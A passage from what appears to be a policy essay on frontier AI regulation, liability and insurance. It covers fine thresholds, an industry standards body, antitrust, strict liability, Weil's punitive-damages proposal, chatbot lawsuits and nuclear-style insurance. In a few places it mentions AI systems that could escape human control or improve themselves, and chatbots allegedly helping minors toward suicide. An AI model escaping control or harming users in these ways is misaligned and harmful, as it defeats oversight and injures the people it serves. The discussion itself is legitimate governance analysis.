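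The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which would protect small companies from growing costs, but could not lower them. Lowering them may sometimes be necessary, because if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, its developer would escape the law until Congress amended it.

Flat fines favor large companies, while a fine based on revenue, as in Europe, burdens companies of different sizes equally. Who writes the safety standard matters at least as much, because large developers could ask for expensive procedures that they already follow, even if cheaper ones would be equally safe. That risk is greatest when the developers write the rules themselves.

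### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to a September report by the technology publication The Information, summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the private regulator for stockbrokers, but without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

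A shared standard, under which every developer ran the same tests and reported incidents in the same way, could still help outsiders compare developers and let each company see whether its rivals were being careful. In Askell and colleagues' model, a company that trusts its rivals to be careful is more likely to show restraint itself. Certification could also stop developers from hiring unqualified auditors, if they agreed to use only certified ones.

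The plan lacks the compulsory membership and public supervision that gave FINRA its power, and the companies haven't explained what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules. Meta has reportedly opposed the plan. If Meta stays out, the members must decide whether to accept costs that a large competitor avoids, and in their own frameworks developers already readily cite careless rivals as a reason to relax safeguards. As proposed, the body looks more like the chemical industry's program, which had no penalties for violating its codes.

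Cooperation between rivals also raises antitrust questions. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Rivals can probably agree on how to test a model without much legal risk, since companies in many industries set technical standards together. Agreeing to delay releases or slow research is much riskier, because it would directly limit competition and customers would get new products later.

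Developers could therefore cooperate most easily on the measures that cost them least. The measures that would most reduce the pressure to race, such as a common waiting period or speed limit, are the hardest to adopt without government approval. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally with a public agency checking that companies weren't using them to raise prices or exclude newcomers. It could also impose a waiting period directly, so developers would not need to agree on one.

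## Liability and insurance

California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, but a lawsuit can cost a company thousands of times as much. Liability law makes a company pay the people it harms, so it bears more of the cost of that harm. Insurance can turn that possible future payment into a premium that the company pays now and that rises with the danger of its models.

### Negligence and strict liability

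Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. Under negligence, the usual American rule, victims must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured them. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities that can cause great harm despite precautions, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Only a few companies train frontier models, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so developing these models fits the "uncommon" requirement better than using them does.

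Negligence and strict liability give a developer different reasons to act on a red team's finding. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs the developer $300 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the developer could pay full damages, releasing early would cost it up to $1 billion in expected damages under a negligence rule, because a court would probably call the release negligent when a delay prevents far more expected harm than it costs. Waiting would cost $300 million and leave the developer owing nothing for any accident that still happened, so it would wait if it thought victims had more than a 30 percent chance of winning. Under strict liability it would still owe damages after waiting, so it would wait only if it expected to pay at least 40 percent of the harm.

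Negligence can work better when everyone knows which precaution is reasonable, but worse when the red team proposes a new one. Suppose an untried safeguard costs $100 million and would cut the remaining chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, preventing $150 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes would buy the safeguard. Under negligence, the developer would have little reason to buy it unless a court might later decide that a careful company would have done so.

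Victims may also struggle to prove negligence in a field with few settled standards. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need for such proof as one of two main gaps in American law. The other is the limited availability of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

### When a finding becomes evidence

Developers have a reason not to commission red-team reports, because victims can use them as evidence they would otherwise lack. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm through a flaw that would cost $30 million to fix. If nobody at the company has documented the flaw, victims have a 20 percent chance of winning in court, and the company expects to pay $10 million. If the company ignores a report describing the flaw, the victims' chance of winning rises to 80 percent and the expected payment to $40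 million.

Once the report exists, the company makes the repair, because it costs $30 million and the company would expect to lose $40 million without it. If the company had never run the test, it would have expected to lose only $10 million. The test therefore leaves the company $20 million worse off, even though the repair prevents $50 million of expected harm.

Plaintiffs use companies' own knowledge against them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight states that cite warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Dozens of states made similar claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the states' claim that the company marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety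 risks." These cases show that the legal danger is real, but not that any developer has tested less because of it.

Several remedies could make looking worthwhile:

- **Strict liability** would make the company in the example expect to pay $50 million with or without a report, so finding and repairing the flaw would save it $20 million. Punitive damages for ignoring a known danger could bring some of the problem back.
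- **A duty to test** would let courts treat the failure to look as negligence in itself. Laws that require risk assessments help to establish such a duty, but a company could still choose tests that are unlikely to find much.
- **Protection for companies that repair what they find** would stop plaintiffs from using some reports in court. Federal evidence rules already bar them from using a later repair to prove negligence, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations.

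Protection for internal reports should depend on a prompt repair. If every report were protected, a company could document a danger, ignore it and hide the document from the victims. Companies can already keep some research confidential by involving their lawyers, and courts may have to decide when that is legitimate. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge in a case about teenagers and social media had concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege.

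### Harms too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it might cause. For example, if a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $50 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so even with a perfect court system it expects to pay at most $5 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

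Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion in harm. A $3 billion precaution that halved this chance would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the company at most $2.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not take it. The company also would not gain financially from reducing the possible harm to $1 trillion, since either amount would bankrupt it. Weil makes this point in Noema, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

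Much smaller harms can have the same effect on a small company. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million for its assets. Unless the auction raises the price, creditors will receive less than 40 cents per dollar on average, and anyone who wins a lawsuit against the company may have to share that money with them.

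Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly the money available to victims can shrink, although lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." A start-up can also take larger risks than an established company because its owners have less to lose.

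### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI model causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the developer took. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

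In the example above, the company avoids paying for $45 billion of the expected harm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model first causes a smaller accident that reveals the same weakness, such as a $100 million attack on a hospital network. Punitive damages of $90 billion after that accident would add the missing $45 billion to the company's expected costs. The damages would be lower if the company had halved the catastrophic risk beforehand, so it would have a financial reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for.

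The proposal works only if such accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one were only 5 percent, the damages would have to be $900 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. The scheme would not apply to a catastrophe that came without a warning accident.

Developers might also prevent the accidents that trigger damages without reducing the underlying danger. For example, they could train a model never to attack hospitals but leave it able to escape human control. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a problem. He proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each kind of accident is linked to the uninsurable risk, so that a developer would pay most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. This is a good solution in principle, but courts would have to measure a relationship that AI researchers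 themselves don't understand well.

Awards this large raise a constitutional problem. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $90 billion would be 900 times the harm from the hospital attack. Legislation could make larger awards easier to justify, but courts would still have to accept them. Making a company pay for every harm might also lead it to withhold a model worth releasing, because developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring and users keep the rest.

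Other legal scholars give tort law a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deserves the central role because it directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. It also lets developers, who know their models best, choose the cheapest precautions. But a regulator can stop a dangerous release without estimating how much the developer should pay for a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to use regulation for the largest harms.

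### What lawsuits over chatbots have changed

Most of the suits so far concern harm to individual users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with the company's chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the case was settled and prompted a wave of other suits. Late in 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it.

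Those changes, especially Character.AI's decision to give up a feature popular with teenagers, suggest that liability can influence a product. But legislators, regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

The number of cases has kept growing. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October 2026. In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. The law remains unsettled. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families in a San Francisco courtroom who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

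States have more money and investigative power than most families. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Iowa's separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents could extend liability to models that aren't yet on sale.

Some of these suits seek control over future models as well as money. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states, it reports, want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it had paused training its most capable models. The suit probably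 didn't cause the pause, since OpenAI had attributed its slowdowns to security failures and test results.

#### The Meta settlement

A much larger case shows what states can win, although it concerned Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled claims that it had deliberately designed the two platforms to addict children and had hidden the harm. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Law360 reports that a federal judge approved the deal with 29 states the same day. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

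The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the $17.1 billion settlement equals about 31 days of revenue. Meta also agreed to limit children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and check users' ages more carefully. Some of these changes could directly reduce its advertising income.

The settlement came five years after newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and three years after the states sued. An AI developer could train many generations of models in that time. Meta's reforms also depend partly on TikTok and YouTube taking similar action, according to another Associated Press report. Meta wanted protection against losing users to less careful rivals, even under a court-approved settlement.

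#### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

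An order to stop would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it would take effect before anyone had to pay for a catastrophe. But the nonprofits first have to show they can sue. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their argument that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. They must also persuade a judge to halt a major industry largely on the basis of future harm. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

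The complaint quotes executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." If such statements help plaintiffs win, executives may stop making them, just as companies may stop writing down what their red teams find. Developers also face legal trouble if they slow down together. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down.

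### How insurance could reward safety

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge dangerous developers more. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $200 million if the chance of a claim for the full amount were 2 percent, and $50 million if it were 0.5 percent. The developer in the earlier example would save $150 million by delaying its release, half of the $300 million that the delay costs. If it had to buy at least $20 billion of cover, the saving would offset the full cost of the delay.

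Insurers can also require audits before they sell a policy, or refuse to pay if a developer skips agreed precautions. A developer chooses and pays its insurer, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the resulting accident, so it has a stronger reason to investigate than those auditors had. It needs to keep investigating after the sale, because a developer with generous cover has less reason to be careful. Large deductibles, the part of each loss that the developer pays itself, give it more reason to be careful.

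By 2025 there was a small market for insurance against the ordinary failures of AI products. The start-up Armilla began arranging cover through Lloyd's of London to insure businesses against their chatbots performing worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Both mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI tools. Accidents with these tools are frequent and limited enough to produce useful data.

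Other insurers moved to exclude AI-related claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion can mean that a careful company pays the same premium as a careless one, because neither can buy cover for AI-related claims.

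Frontier developers could insure only a small part of their risk. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.6 percent of the $50 billion harm in the example.

### Mandatory cover and nuclear liability

Governments could require developers to buy more insurance. Weil's liability framework, as Harvard (2026) summarized it for a February talk, includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. More coverage would leave more money for victims and give insurers more reason to inspect the most dangerous models.

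American nuclear plants have worked under a similar requirement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site now needs $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The companies' liability ends there, and Congress decides how to pay for any further damage.

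This arrangement guarantees victims some money and gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. But the cap leaves the public with most of the cost of the worst accidents. In a $100 billion disaster, the industry would pay about 16 percent. The company responsible would lose its reactor, but it might pay victims little more than any other company would. Claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident came to only about $71 million, too little to reach the cap.

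Removing the cap on liability would not by itself solve the problem, because a company may be unable to pay for the largest disasters. Japan set no limit on the liability of the company that owned the Fukushima plant, but required it to insure the site for only 120 billion yen. Compensation after the 2011 disaster exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to rescue the company.

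If five AI developers each promised $10 billion toward a shared fund, it would hold $50 billion, enough to cover only 1 percent of a $5 trillion harm. The fund would still cover many accidents short of a catastrophe and would give developers a reason to watch one another.

### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, and they have none yet from an AI catastrophe. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and the following year Congress agreed that the federal government would pay part of future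 losses.

Supporters of AI insurance can reply that insurers began covering nuclear plants when those plants had almost no accident record. Insurers can use engineering studies and hypothetical scenarios when past losses provide little information. They can reward safety without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, as long as they can tell which developers are safer and charge them less. Comparing developers is easier than estimating that probability, but poor tests could still lead insurers to charge a less safe developer less.

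If the law required developers to insure a model before releasing it, a developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to make the model safer, accept a smaller release or wait. This would give insurers considerable power over frontier AI, and they might be too cautious, since they would pay for accidents without sharing in most of the benefits. Governments could reduce that caution by covering losses above a limit, as Congress did for terrorism, but developers would then have less reason to prevent the largest disasters unless the government charged them for the risk.
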